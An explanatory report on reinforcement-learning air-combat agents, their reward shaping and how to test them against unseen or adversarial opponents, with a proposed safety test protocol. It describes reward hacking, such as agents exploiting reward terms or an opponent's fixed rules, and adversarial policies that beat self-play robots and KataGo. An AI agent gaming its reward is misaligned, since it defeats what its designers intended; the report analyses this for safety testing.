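- The control-zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there.
- The aggressive shooter goes for the shots that do most damage, even if they leave it open to a counterattack.
- The conservative shooter tries to hold a firing position, even if its shots do little damage.

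The fourth network, the selector, picks ten times a second which of the three policies will fly the jet for the next five commands. The engineers trained the policies for up to a month, froze them, and then trained the selector for up to a week.

This design makes the agent easier to inspect, because a log of the selector's choices shows which style the agent was using at each moment. But evidence about each policy alone is little help in predicting how the three behave together. Although each had already learned to stay above the altitude limit, Pope and colleagues gave the selector its own penalty for flying low, to keep it from learning to switch between policies in ways that took the jet too close to the ground.

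All four networks learned by a method called soft actor-critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and a correct estimate *Q* would satisfy, on average,

Q(s, a) = r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *s′* and *a′* are the next situation and action, and π(a′|s′) is how likely the policy is to choose *a′* in *s′*. Subtracting the logarithm of π(a′|s′) gives the policy a bonus for varying its choices, which keeps it exploring. α sets the size of the bonus. Training adjusts the critic to bring the two sides of the equation closer, and adjusts the actor towards actions with high critic values. The method stores millions of past steps and learns from them repeatedly, which helps when the simulator is slow.

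The discount factor γ was 0.99, compounded at every step. At 50 steps a second, a penalty one second away counted for 61% of its value, and a penalty four seconds away counted for 13%. A pilot who dives steeply through 5,000 feet has about four seconds to start pulling out, so training gave the three flying policies a rather weak incentive to plan that far ahead. The selector took fewer steps per second, so an event four seconds away still counted for 67% of its value.

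### How the rewards taught head-on attack

The engineers shaped PHANG-MAN's reward with advice from fighter pilots, adding terms for position, closing speed, altitude, aiming at the opponent and being aimed at.

The position terms differ between the policies. Let θ be the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. For the control-zone policy, the position term is roughly 1 − θ/180 when the agent is behind the opponent's wingtip line and −1 when it is in front. For the two shooters, the term is −(θ/180)^(4/9), which depends only on where the agent is pointing. Three positions show the difference:

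| Agent's position | Control-zone policy | Shooters |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, nose on it | +1 | 0 (the best possible) |
| Head-on, nose on the opponent | −1 | 0 (the best possible) |
| Opponent directly behind | −1 | −1 |

The shooters' reward term is as high for a head-on attack as for an attack from behind. Pope and colleagues report that the shooter policies accordingly learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

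The gun terms in the reward did little to discourage head-on passes. The conservative shooter earned up to 3 points per step for aiming at the opponent and lost up to 3 when the opponent aimed at it. At most firing distances, these cancel out when two jets point straight at each other, so an agent that aims slightly better than its opponents gains from head-on passes on average.

Nothing in the reward directly discouraged a head-on collision. Pope and colleagues list only three ways for a fight to end (gun damage, the altitude limit and the clock). One reward term was meant to stop the agent from getting too close, but it applied only to the control-zone policy and only behind the opponent, to prevent overshooting. As printed, its formula penalises distances above 800 feet instead of those below. This is probably a misprint, but it gives a safety reviewer good reason to ask for the code as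 well as the description.

The altitude penalty has a similar problem. It is half its full size at 1,300 feet and negligible above 1,500, so it did not discourage the agent from flying at 2,000 feet, which is below the Air Force's 5,000-foot floor for unrestricted manoeuvring. A team that wanted to fly such an agent would have to retrain it with the real floor or show that a monitor enforces it.

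### Unintended lessons

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds an effective way to earn reward that its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping types, one where the reward is flawed and one where the reward may be reasonable but the simulator lets the agent do things it shouldn't be able to do. PHANG-MAN's head-on attacks are only partly an example, because they were a legitimate way to win the contest and become a fault when someone wants to reuse the agent under training rules. The distinction still helps to identify the repair, which is a new reward term if the reward ignores the direction of attack, or a collision model if the simulator ignores collisions.

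According to Pope and colleagues, PHANG-MAN also learned to give away near victories, which hurt it in the contest. Fights often ended soon after the first shot, sometimes within a single step, so the shooters got little practice at firing and being fired at. The engineers therefore gave both aircraft ten times the normal health while training the shooters. They also didn't tell the agent how much health its opponent had left. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught the agent to prefer a good position for the next exchange to finishing the current one.

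In the final against Heron Systems, PHANG-MAN seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet, while Heron's agent kept attacking. The published reward suggests another explanation. PHANG-MAN's reward for aiming at an opponent fades quickly below 1,000 feet and is only about 2% of its full value at 800, while the penalty for being aimed at stays near its full value down to about 500 feet. At 800 feet, the agent therefore stood to gain almost no reward for aiming but risked nearly the full penalty. The contest's damage rule, however, awarded the most damage at these distances. Both explanations may be right, and an experiment that changed one setting at a time could separate them.

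Turning away early would be safer, but the engineers did not choose it for that reason, and it would offer little assurance even if they had. An agent that keeps its distance because of a detail in its gun reward may stop doing so when someone adjusts that detail to win more fights.

Designers have tried to close such loopholes one at a time. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a dogfighting agent that receives its final reward only if a missile destroys the opponent, so ramming earns it nothing. But this discourages ramming less than a penalty would, and another term in the reward encourages the agent to keep closing the distance.

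Curriculum learning, in which the agent masters easy tasks before harder ones, can reduce the need for shaped rewards. DeMay and colleagues used it with self-play to train the Johns Hopkins laboratory's own agents. Another drawback of shaping, they point out, is that the designer specifies part of the solution in advance and may rule out better ones.

### Choosing the opponents

PHANG-MAN trained against about 30 opponents as well as itself. It started with easy, scripted opponents. Once it was winning more often than losing, the engineers added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, its individual policies, and agents meant to imitate rival teams. After 100 fights against each opponent, the training program began choosing opponents based on recent results, so that the agent spent more time fighting those it did worse against. Each opponent appeared in between 0.2% and 11.7% of fights.

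The lower limit guards against forgetting, since an agent that no longer meets an old opponent may lose the ability to beat it. The upper limit keeps the agent from specialising in one rival. Neither limit prepares the agent for a style of fighting that is missing from the pool. Many of the harder opponents were also related to PHANG-MAN, and the team chose which version to enter by its record against three of them.

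PHANG-MAN's schedule measures difficulty by wins and losses, which suits a contest. A developer concerned with safety could use the same method but choose the opponents that most often lead the agent to break a limit. An opponent that loses every fight could still be valuable if its flying leads to near-collisions, but the schedule would have reduced its share of the fights to the minimum.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

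DARPA used the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres before committing money and aircraft to the larger ACE programme. The eight teams ranged from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin and had less than a year to prepare. In the first two events, in November 2019 and January 2020, their agents fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins laboratory. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the best had learned through self-play.

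The final event took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another on the second. On the third day, the top four met in knockout matches of 20 fights, each starting from a neutral position. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2, and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4 in the final match.

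Heron's agent won by flying straight at its opponents and shooting accurately. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision, and that it scored 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times. It won the final against PHANG-MAN 16–4 because it had a large advantage in the first nose-to-nose exchange, which PHANG-MAN usually did not survive. Pope and colleagues say that Heron's agent often had little health left at the end of these fights, and that when PHANG-MAN did survive the exchange, it could generally gain and hold the better position. PHANG-MAN also scored 7% more shots overall, but from farther away, where each did less damage.

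Heron's agent then fought a human pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the opponent's direction when it was out of view and flashed red when Banger was taking damage. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick kills at the merge, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that Banger never fired a shot.

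After four losses, Banger said the "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" and promised to try something different, according to Verdict. In the fifth fight, Banger manoeuvred sharply up and down instead of turning in a single geometric plane. DeMay and colleagues say this was the only fight in which Banger got through the early merges, though the agent still won.

Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, and one longer fight is not enough to show that the new tactic worked. The change does suggest that part of the agent's advantage came from using an attack that training rules forbid pilots to practise. A fairer test of skill would have involved several pilots with time to learn how the agent fought. DARPA did plan to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the agents, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16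 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, and Pope and colleagues say it took shots from head-on and from the side. Two different agents therefore beat human experts with a similar approach, which makes a fluke less likely and suggests that the contest's rules rewarded this approach.

Those rules covered only one-against-one fights with forward-firing guns, and the agents had perfect information about the opponent's position, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. An agent that wins by aiming well depends heavily on that information. At 1,000 feet, one degree corresponds to about 17 feet, and a jet crossing in front at 700 ft/s covers that distance in 0.025 seconds. Even a slightly late position report could spoil the shot unless the agent corrected for the delay. The damage rule also ignored the time bullets need to reach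 a moving target.

Justin Mock, who commentated for DARPA, praised the agent's "superhuman aiming ability" but said that the trials were not definitive. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the programme manager, also qualified the result in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), saying that the agent had beaten a human "in this limited environment".

### From duels to teams

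Researchers have since applied PHANG-MAN's division of labour to fights between groups of aircraft. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, F-16s and slower A-4s each have an attack, an engage and a defend policy, which control the stick and throttle directly. A "commander" policy chooses which of the three each aircraft uses.

Each flying policy trains through four levels. The opponent first flies to random points, then pursues the agent, then uses a copy of the agent's policy, and finally uses a mixture of the policies from the third level. In one-against-one fights, the F-16 attack policy from the fourth level beat its third-level version 64% of the time and lost 15% of the time. The commander then trained in three-against-three fights.

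In 1,000 test fights at each size, the commander's team won 90% of three-against-three fights and lost 7%. In fights of ten against ten, which it had not trained for, it won 83% and lost 11%. A single policy without a commander won no fights at any size, but it had also trained without the four-level curriculum, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the curriculum. The enemy teams chose among the same kinds of policies that the commander had met in training, although they attacked more often.

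The rewards again affect how much risk an agent will accept. The attack policy can earn up to 10 points for a kill, with the highest reward intended for attacks from behind. It loses 5 if an enemy shoots it down, and also 5 if it hits the ground. Leaving aside the smaller terms, an attack with a chance *p* of a perfect kill and otherwise certain loss is worthwhile when

10p − 5(1 − p) > 0

or whenever *p* is above one third. The policy therefore has reason to attack even when it is nearly twice as likely to die as to win. For the commander, whose kill reward reaches only 5, the threshold is one half. These numbers may suit a simulated battle between expendable aircraft. They would be hard to defend with a safety pilot aboard, and treating a crash as no worse than a lost fight would be harder still.

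The same Swiss group has connected its agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, so that people can fly with or against them. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) report an 80% win rate in ten-against-ten fights between agents, but no results against people. They plan to collect feedback from pilots, which might reveal weaknesses that don't show up in fights between related agents.

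### Missiles as well as guns

An agent with missiles must also decide when to use its limited supply. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, a simulated F-16 carries a gun, five short-range missiles and five defensive countermeasures. The agent decides whether to use one of these and sets the flight controls ten times a second.

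This is difficult because each launch affects how the agent should fly next. After firing a missile, the agent may need to keep the target in view, while releasing a countermeasure gives it a chance to turn back and attack. The method, called TART, trains the network to match each decision and the events leading up to it with the manoeuvre that followed. It sorts these combinations into a limited set of tactical patterns, and the chosen pattern guides how the agent flies.

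TART destroyed its opponent in 94.8% of the easy fights, where it started behind an unarmed aircraft. Its success rate was 90.8% at medium difficulty and 76.8% in the hard fights, which began with an immediate merge against an armed, learned opponent. The best of four older methods succeeded in 65.4% of the hard fights. These figures are averages over five training runs, so the improvement probably isn't due to one lucky run. But the opponents stayed fixed throughout training and testing.

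The simulator also ignored invalid requests, such as an attempt to fire a missile without a valid lock, and did not deduct a missile for them. This kept training efficient, but it may have left the agent with little reason to avoid them. If engineers moved the policy to an aircraft with different launch checks, they could not assume that it had learned when firing was inappropriate. The safety case would need to cover those checks as part of the system and include tests of what happens when they fail.

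### Learned policies inside hand-written programs

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* puts the learned policy inside a hand-written behaviour tree, a set of rules arranged by priority. The policy chooses only a heading and an airspeed. The simulated fights were two against two, beyond visual range and at constant altitude.

When the study's designers rewarded each of the two aircraft separately, for example for getting closer to an enemy, the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left gaps in their formation. The designers therefore rewarded the pair for their combined position. Brazilian fighter pilots who reviewed the recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed. However, the comparison of the two kinds of reward came from informal early tests, and the opponents did not adapt.

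A training episode ended whenever a hand-written rule with higher priority, such as collision avoidance, took control from the learned policy. The policy therefore had no experience of what happened after a takeover or of regaining control. It also received no specific penalty for causing one. A policy trained this way might routinely rely on the collision-avoidance rule, so reviewers would want to know how often that rule took over and what situations it had to recover from.

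The same study also tried learning from demonstrations, which avoids the need to write a reward. A pilot flew a "pop-up" attack on a ground target 30 times in an F-16 simulator, and networks learned to copy the stick and throttle movements. The best network, which took recent history into account, explained 97% of the variation in the pilot's commands. Without inputs such as velocities and accelerations, this fell to 67%. Copying a pilot may teach an agent habits that are hard to express as a reward, such as a smooth recovery. But an agent can end up in situations the pilot never entered, and 30 similar flights by one pilot contain few examples of how to get out of trouble.

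### Direct control or an autopilot

PHANG-MAN, the Swiss agents and TART learn to fly the aircraft as well as to fight. Many other agents give commands to a conventional autopilot. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses 12 commands, such as turning 30 degrees towards the target or diving, and *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) uses ten. The agents in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) choose heading changes in steps of 15 degrees and one of nine speed settings.

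The main advantage of giving an agent a working autopilot is that the agent is easier to train. It does not have to spend millions of steps learning not to crash, and it has far fewer actions to explore. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, add that one policy can then fly several types of aircraft, because each type has its own controller to carry out the same commands. Pope and colleagues argue against this approach for dogfighting, saying that high-level commands restrict what an agent can do and may make it less effective.

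Sun and Tan tested how well a policy transfers between aircraft in simulated long-range combat. They trained it only on the F-16, then ran 960 fights with each of five aircraft against a fixed opponent. In the F-22, the policy won 80% of its fights with that aircraft's own controller settings and none with the F-16's. Across the four aircraft it had not trained on, the average win rate was 45.5% with each aircraft's own settings and 13.2% with the F-16's. Only summary figures from these older runs remain, and the experiment measured wins, not safety. Still, the fall from 80% to zero with an unchanged policy shows why a safety case has to cover the controller settings as carefully as the network.

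Engineers can also use established methods to test whether an autopilot respects limits on load factor and angle of attack, whatever the learned policy commands. If the policy moves the stick directly, the aircraft's flight control system or a separate monitor must enforce those limits against any sequence of stick movements.

The disadvantage at close range is that many autopilot-based agents decide too slowly. The table gives the distance that two jets would cover between decisions if they closed at 1,760 ft/s (1,200 mph):

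| Agent | What it commands | Time between decisions | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHANG-MAN | Stick, rudder and throttle | 0.02 seconds | 35 feet |
| TART | Stick, rudder, throttle and weapons | 0.1 seconds | 176 feet |
| Sun and Tan's | Heading, altitude, speed and weapons | 0.4 seconds | 704 feet |
| The behaviour-tree agent | Heading and airspeed | About 5 seconds | 8,800 feet |

The last two agents were built for long-range combat, where those intervals are reasonable. In a dogfight, an agent that decides every 0.4 seconds could close the whole 500-foot separation before its next decision. Heading steps of 15 degrees are much too coarse to aim a gun that needs the nose within one degree.

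A dogfighting agent could send an autopilot faster and finer commands, such as a load factor and a bank angle updated 20 times a second. The agent would keep much of the freedom of direct control while an ordinary controller protected the airframe. This would not prevent a collision, because even a perfectly flown 7 g turn can lead into the other aircraft.

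## Testing against opponents the agent has not met

A dogfighting agent has to stay safe against pilots it never met in training. Good results against its training opponents can mislead for three reasons. The agent may have adapted to those opponents' habits, which is called overfitting. It may belong to a cycle, in which agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so its record depends on which other agents took part. Or an opponent may study the agent and search for a weakness. Testers can detect overfitting by using new opponents, and can detect a cycle by reporting results for each opponent separately. A deliberate search is harder to guard against because testers have to search as hard as the opponent would.

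### Overfitting to familiar opponents

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured overfitting in laser tag, a simulated game in which two players move around a map and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Several pairs of players were trained identically except for the random numbers at the start, then swapped partners. Players who had learned a general skill would have scored about as well after the swap. On the smallest map, the pairs' average combined score fell from 30.4 to 20.0 (34%). On the largest, where the players saw less of each other, it fell from 20.2 to 5.7 (72%). In two other games, where the players could mostly ignore each other, the loss was at most about 2%. A dogfight is much more like laser tag, since almost every good move depends on what the other jet is doing.

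There is similar evidence from simulated air combat. Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, trained an F-16 agent that picks one of eight standard manoeuvres every second. Its training opponent followed hand-written rules. It climbed if it went below 1,000 metres (about 3,300 feet), made escape manoeuvres when chased, used "yo-yos" (short climbs or dives that adjust its speed) at longer range, and otherwise pursued the agent. Han and colleagues then took the best of ten trained agents and removed some of the opponent's rules, with 400 random starting positions for each version:

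| Opponent | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, as in training | 85.75% | 9.25% |
| No yo-yos | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| No escape manoeuvres | 70% | 15.25% |
| No climb rule | 55.75% | 31.25% |
| Pursuit only | 54% | 30.5% |

The agent did much worse against simpler opponents because it had learned to exploit the climb rule, which those opponents did not follow. In one fight that Han and colleagues analyse, it led its opponent down for almost two minutes until the rule forced the opponent to climb, and then attacked from behind.

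Pilots in mock combat may not manoeuvre freely below 5,000 feet. An agent that trains only against opponents who respect this floor might learn to win simulated fights by drawing them down towards it, which would bring both jets closer to the ground.

The opponent in the second row of the table, which does not use yo-yos, was new to the agent, but the result hardly changed because the fights almost never reached the range at which the yo-yo rule applies. The number of unseen opponents in a test therefore means little unless they fly differently in the situations that occur.

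### Cycles and misleading ratings

Suppose A beats B in 80% of fights, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. Each agent wins half its fights overall, so a league table would rank them equally. A would look excellent if tested only against B and poor if tested only against C.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, hide this. They give each player a single number *r*, and *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) writes the predicted chance that A beats B as

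P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In these units, an 80% chance needs a rating gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. A would therefore have to be 1.39 above B, B 1.39 above C, and C 1.39 above A. No ratings can satisfy all three conditions, because the gaps around a loop must add up to zero and these add up to 4.16. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives a zero sum around every loop as the general condition for Elo to reproduce a set of win rates. If the three agents meet equally often, the best-fitting ratings are equal, and Elo predicts 50% for every fight, which is wrong by 30 percentage points each time.

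A simple average depends just as much on the mix of opponents. A would win 74% of its fights against a test pool of nine agents that fly like B and one that flies like C, but only 26% if the proportions were reversed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that such near-copies can distort Elo ratings too. This matters for dogfighting agents because developers often fill their pools with earlier versions of the same agent.

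Cycles occur in complicated games, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites examples from the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II. In air combat, Pope and colleagues found that none of PHANG-MAN's flying policies was best against every opponent. Per 100 fights, the conservative shooter won 28 against the most aggressive versions of the complete agent and 22 against the most defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter won 19 and 22 respectively. These differences are too small to establish a cycle, but this kind of pattern can produce one.

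### How test opponents decided PHANG-MAN's version

The Lockheed Martin team had to choose one version of PHANG-MAN for the AlphaDogfight final. It tested each candidate in 100 fights against each of three opponents and added up wins minus losses. Version 9b had the highest total and went to the final. Version 11b came second:

| Opponent | 9b: wins − losses | 11b: wins − losses |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of PHANG-MAN | 64 − 15 = 49 | 61 − 14 = 47 |
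| Conservative shooter | 62 − 26 = 36 | 61 − 18 = 43 |
| Aggressive shooter | 65 − 16 = 49 | 62 − 26 = 36 |
| Total | 134 | 126 |

Version 11b did better against the conservative shooter, by 43 to 36. If the team had left out the aggressive shooter, 11b would have led by 90 to 85 and presumably gone to the final, with no change to either agent.

Chance could also explain the result. If the fights were independent, random variation would typically shift the gap between the two totals by about 19 points, more than twice the actual gap of 8. Every version flew the same 50 starting positions from both sides, which may have reduced this variation somewhat. Even so, the table is weak evidence that 9b was better.

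None of the opponents was really new, either, since two are components of both versions and the third is their predecessor. Pope and colleagues chose the three because they resembled earlier versions of their rivals' agents, which was sensible preparation for a contest. For a safety case, though, these 300 fights provide almost no evidence about performance against unseen opponents.

### Exploitability

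A test against chosen opponents can always miss the one that matters. Exploitability avoids this problem in principle, because it measures how well the best possible opponent would do against a fixed policy. If *u*(σ, π) is the average score of opponent σ against policy π, then

exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here *v* is the score the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, *v* is zero in an even fight. In the three-agent cycle, C scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 against A, so A's exploitability is at least 0.6. The same bound holds for B and C, though all three have average Elo ratings.

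Nobody can calculate the maximum for a dogfight, because there are too many possible opponents. Testers can instead train an attacker, which is an agent trained only to beat the fixed policy. If the attacker scores 0.6, exploitability is at least 0.6. A score of zero is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit, because a better attacker may exist.

A safety case needs a second version of this measure, in which the score is the chance that the agent breaks a safety limit. The maximum should cover only opponents who follow the training rules. Otherwise it is uninformative about the agent, because an opponent can break the 500-foot separation by flying into it.

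### Attacks on agents that learned through self-play

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether self-play removes such weaknesses, as it might be expected to, since the agent always trains against an opponent that tries to beat it. The study used simulated robots that had learned two-player games through self-play. In one game, a human-shaped runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, with unlimited practice but no access to the numbers inside the runner's network.

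The new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner then fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attack worked through what the runner observed and not by getting in its way.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. A tester who tried a few odd opponents would have concluded that the runner was robust. The successful attacker needed less than 3% as many training steps as the runner, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

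These robots were less capable than people, so their weakness might have reflected poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but could not read its weights.

The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which looks ahead before each move, and its training took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that blocked this tactic and trained another attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% when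 KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. Even at ten million positions per move, an unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so the estimate gave no useful warning. The attacker beat KataGo, which beats strong human players, yet amateurs could beat the attacker. Go players had used KataGo for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, had never exploited the weakness, so a long record of successful use is a poor substitute for a deliberate search for weaknesses.

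### Retraining against an attack

Training an agent against a known attacker can still leave it vulnerable to new ones. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner this way, the original attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, using a different method of lying on the ground and tripping the runner. In one version of the experiment, the retrained runner could also no longer deal with a normal blocker.

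KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to a small share of its training games, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against a retrained version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's continued practice on attack positions. Another consisted of nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The last was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. New attackers beat all three:

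| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same, with a different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when its opponent examined 4,096 positions. But that attacker had used less than 5% as much compute as the program it was attacking, and the attacker that won 42% had used 26%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to recognise and avoid. KataGo had learned to stop particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general.

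Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. A developer who finds a dangerous habit, retrains the agent and repeats the same test will therefore usually see the agent pass. In a safety case, that pass is good evidence only about that particular attack. To look for other weaknesses, the developer has to train new attackers against the retrained agent.

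### Whether the same could happen in a dogfight

Neither Pope and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report training an attacker against their finished agents. However, Han's agent was itself such an attacker. It trained against one fixed opponent in a simulation with realistic F-16 dynamics and found a weakness in that opponent's rules. This shows that one aircraft can exploit another's fixed habits through ordinary flying, but the opponent followed hand-written rules, so the result doesn't show that learned agents have such habits.

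Aircraft physics probably makes some attacks harder. An opponent can influence the agent mainly through what the agent observes, and a jet has far fewer moving parts to observe than a humanoid robot. PHANG-MAN's simulator described the opponent's motion with about 12 basic numbers, for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Gleave and colleagues' attack worked much less well on four-legged robots, whose joint positions took 15 numbers, than on humanoids, which took 24. A jet also can't lie down, and neither could the attackers in a sumo game where a player that fell over lost immediately. Their win rates against three different victims in that game were 88%, 62% and 45%.

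That is some reason for optimism, though the two kinds of robot differed in more than their number of joints. The physics argument also applies mainly to attacks that confuse the agent with bizarre movements. The ring attack on KataGo used only legal moves and exploited a mistake in how KataGo judged the position. A jet that dives towards the floor or offers a tempting head-on shot could exploit a similar mistake without doing anything unusual for an aircraft.

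Fights that end quickly leave less time to set a trap. Han's agent needed almost two minutes to lead its opponent down, whereas most fights in the AlphaDogfight final ended at the first exchange of fire. But an opponent would need only a few seconds to exploit a weakness in how an agent handles the merge, which is also when a collision is most likely.

The speed of a dogfight limits the agent as well as the attacker. PHANG-MAN chose commands directly from its networks 50 times a second, without searching ahead. KataGo was easiest to beat when it played without search. Search might help a dogfighting agent, but it would have to finish within a small fraction of a second, and attackers still beat KataGo when it used search.

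An enemy would rarely have a copy of the agent to practise against, which seems the best reason to expect fewer successful attacks in war. Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs that it had not trained on. One of the researchers, a Go expert, adapted better, learning the ring attack from game records and winning more than 90% of games against a KataGo program run by someone else. Pilots who fly repeatedly against the same agent, or watch recordings of it, could learn its habits the same way.

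*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* adds that conventional reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single dominant policy, which would make those habits easier for an opponent to learn. Safety engineering also requires the team to freeze the agent after testing so that the evidence still applies to it, but this means the opponent faces an agent that doesn't change.

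The robot and Go experiments make hidden weaknesses likely enough that a safety case should not assume the agent has none. They don't show how common or dangerous such weaknesses are in air combat. Limited access to the agent is also less of an obstacle in testing than in war, because the developers can attack it as often as they like.

### Training against a population

Training against many different opponents should leave fewer weaknesses to find. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, does this systematically. It starts with a small population of policies and repeats four steps:

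1. Play the policies against one another and record the average scores in a table.
2. Use the table to work out how often each side should use each policy, so that neither could gain by changing its mix. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those policies.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against the opponent's mix.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper, which beats it. The best mix is now paper alone, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the population, the best mix plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain against it. The same mix works for the cycle of A, B and C. An agent that picks one of the three at random before each fight wins 50% of its fights against any of them, so none of the three can exploit it.

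*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that PSRO is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium if step 2 finds the exact equilibrium and step 3 finds the exact best reply. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the resulting mix of strategies has zero exploitability. In the worst case, PSRO converges only after the population includes every possible strategy, although *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) reports that the original version of the method, for simpler games, often stops much earlier.

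A team developing a dogfighting agent could not meet these conditions. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that in complex tasks it may not find a good one. If step 3 misses a weakness, the population looks finished when it isn't. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) states that the guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games, which excludes most fights between groups of aircraft.

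The guarantee does not cover even a one-against-one mock dogfight if a collision counts as a loss for both sides, because the game is then not zero-sum. A designer could make it zero-sum by scoring a collision as a draw, but an agent about to lose would then score better by colliding. Zero exploitability in such a game would therefore guarantee something about the agent's score but not about safety.

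Picking a policy at random for each fight also complicates the safety case. Any policy in the population might fly the jet, so the team would have to show that every one is safe. The team could deploy only the newest policy, but it would lose the guarantee, which applies to the mix.

Population training still helps in practice. In laser tag, a faster approximation of PSRO cut the loss caused by unfamiliar partners from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. On the largest map, three levels of training reduced the loss to about 25% and five to about 16%, but ten reduced it only slightly further.

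Developers also train agents against simpler populations of other policies, often called leagues. The policies in a league may not vary much. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, every opponent in the league comes from the previous stage of the same training. A reviewer should ask who built the opponents and how differently they fly. Tseng and colleagues suggested PSRO as a possible defence for Go programs but did not test it, so relying on it for aircraft would be premature.

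### A test protocol

The evidence above suggests a test with four parts: withheld opponents, trained attackers, human pilots, and changes to the aircraft and weapons. Before testing starts, the team should freeze the agent and write down which events count as unsafe, such as flying within 500 feet of the opponent or below 5,000 feet.

The frozen version should include the computer that will run the agent. Pope and colleagues found that the same networks gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. At 50 commands a second, these differences could accumulate and turn a win into a loss. The team solved this by rounding the inputs and outputs. A reviewer should check that similar differences cannot turn a safe pass into a near-collision.

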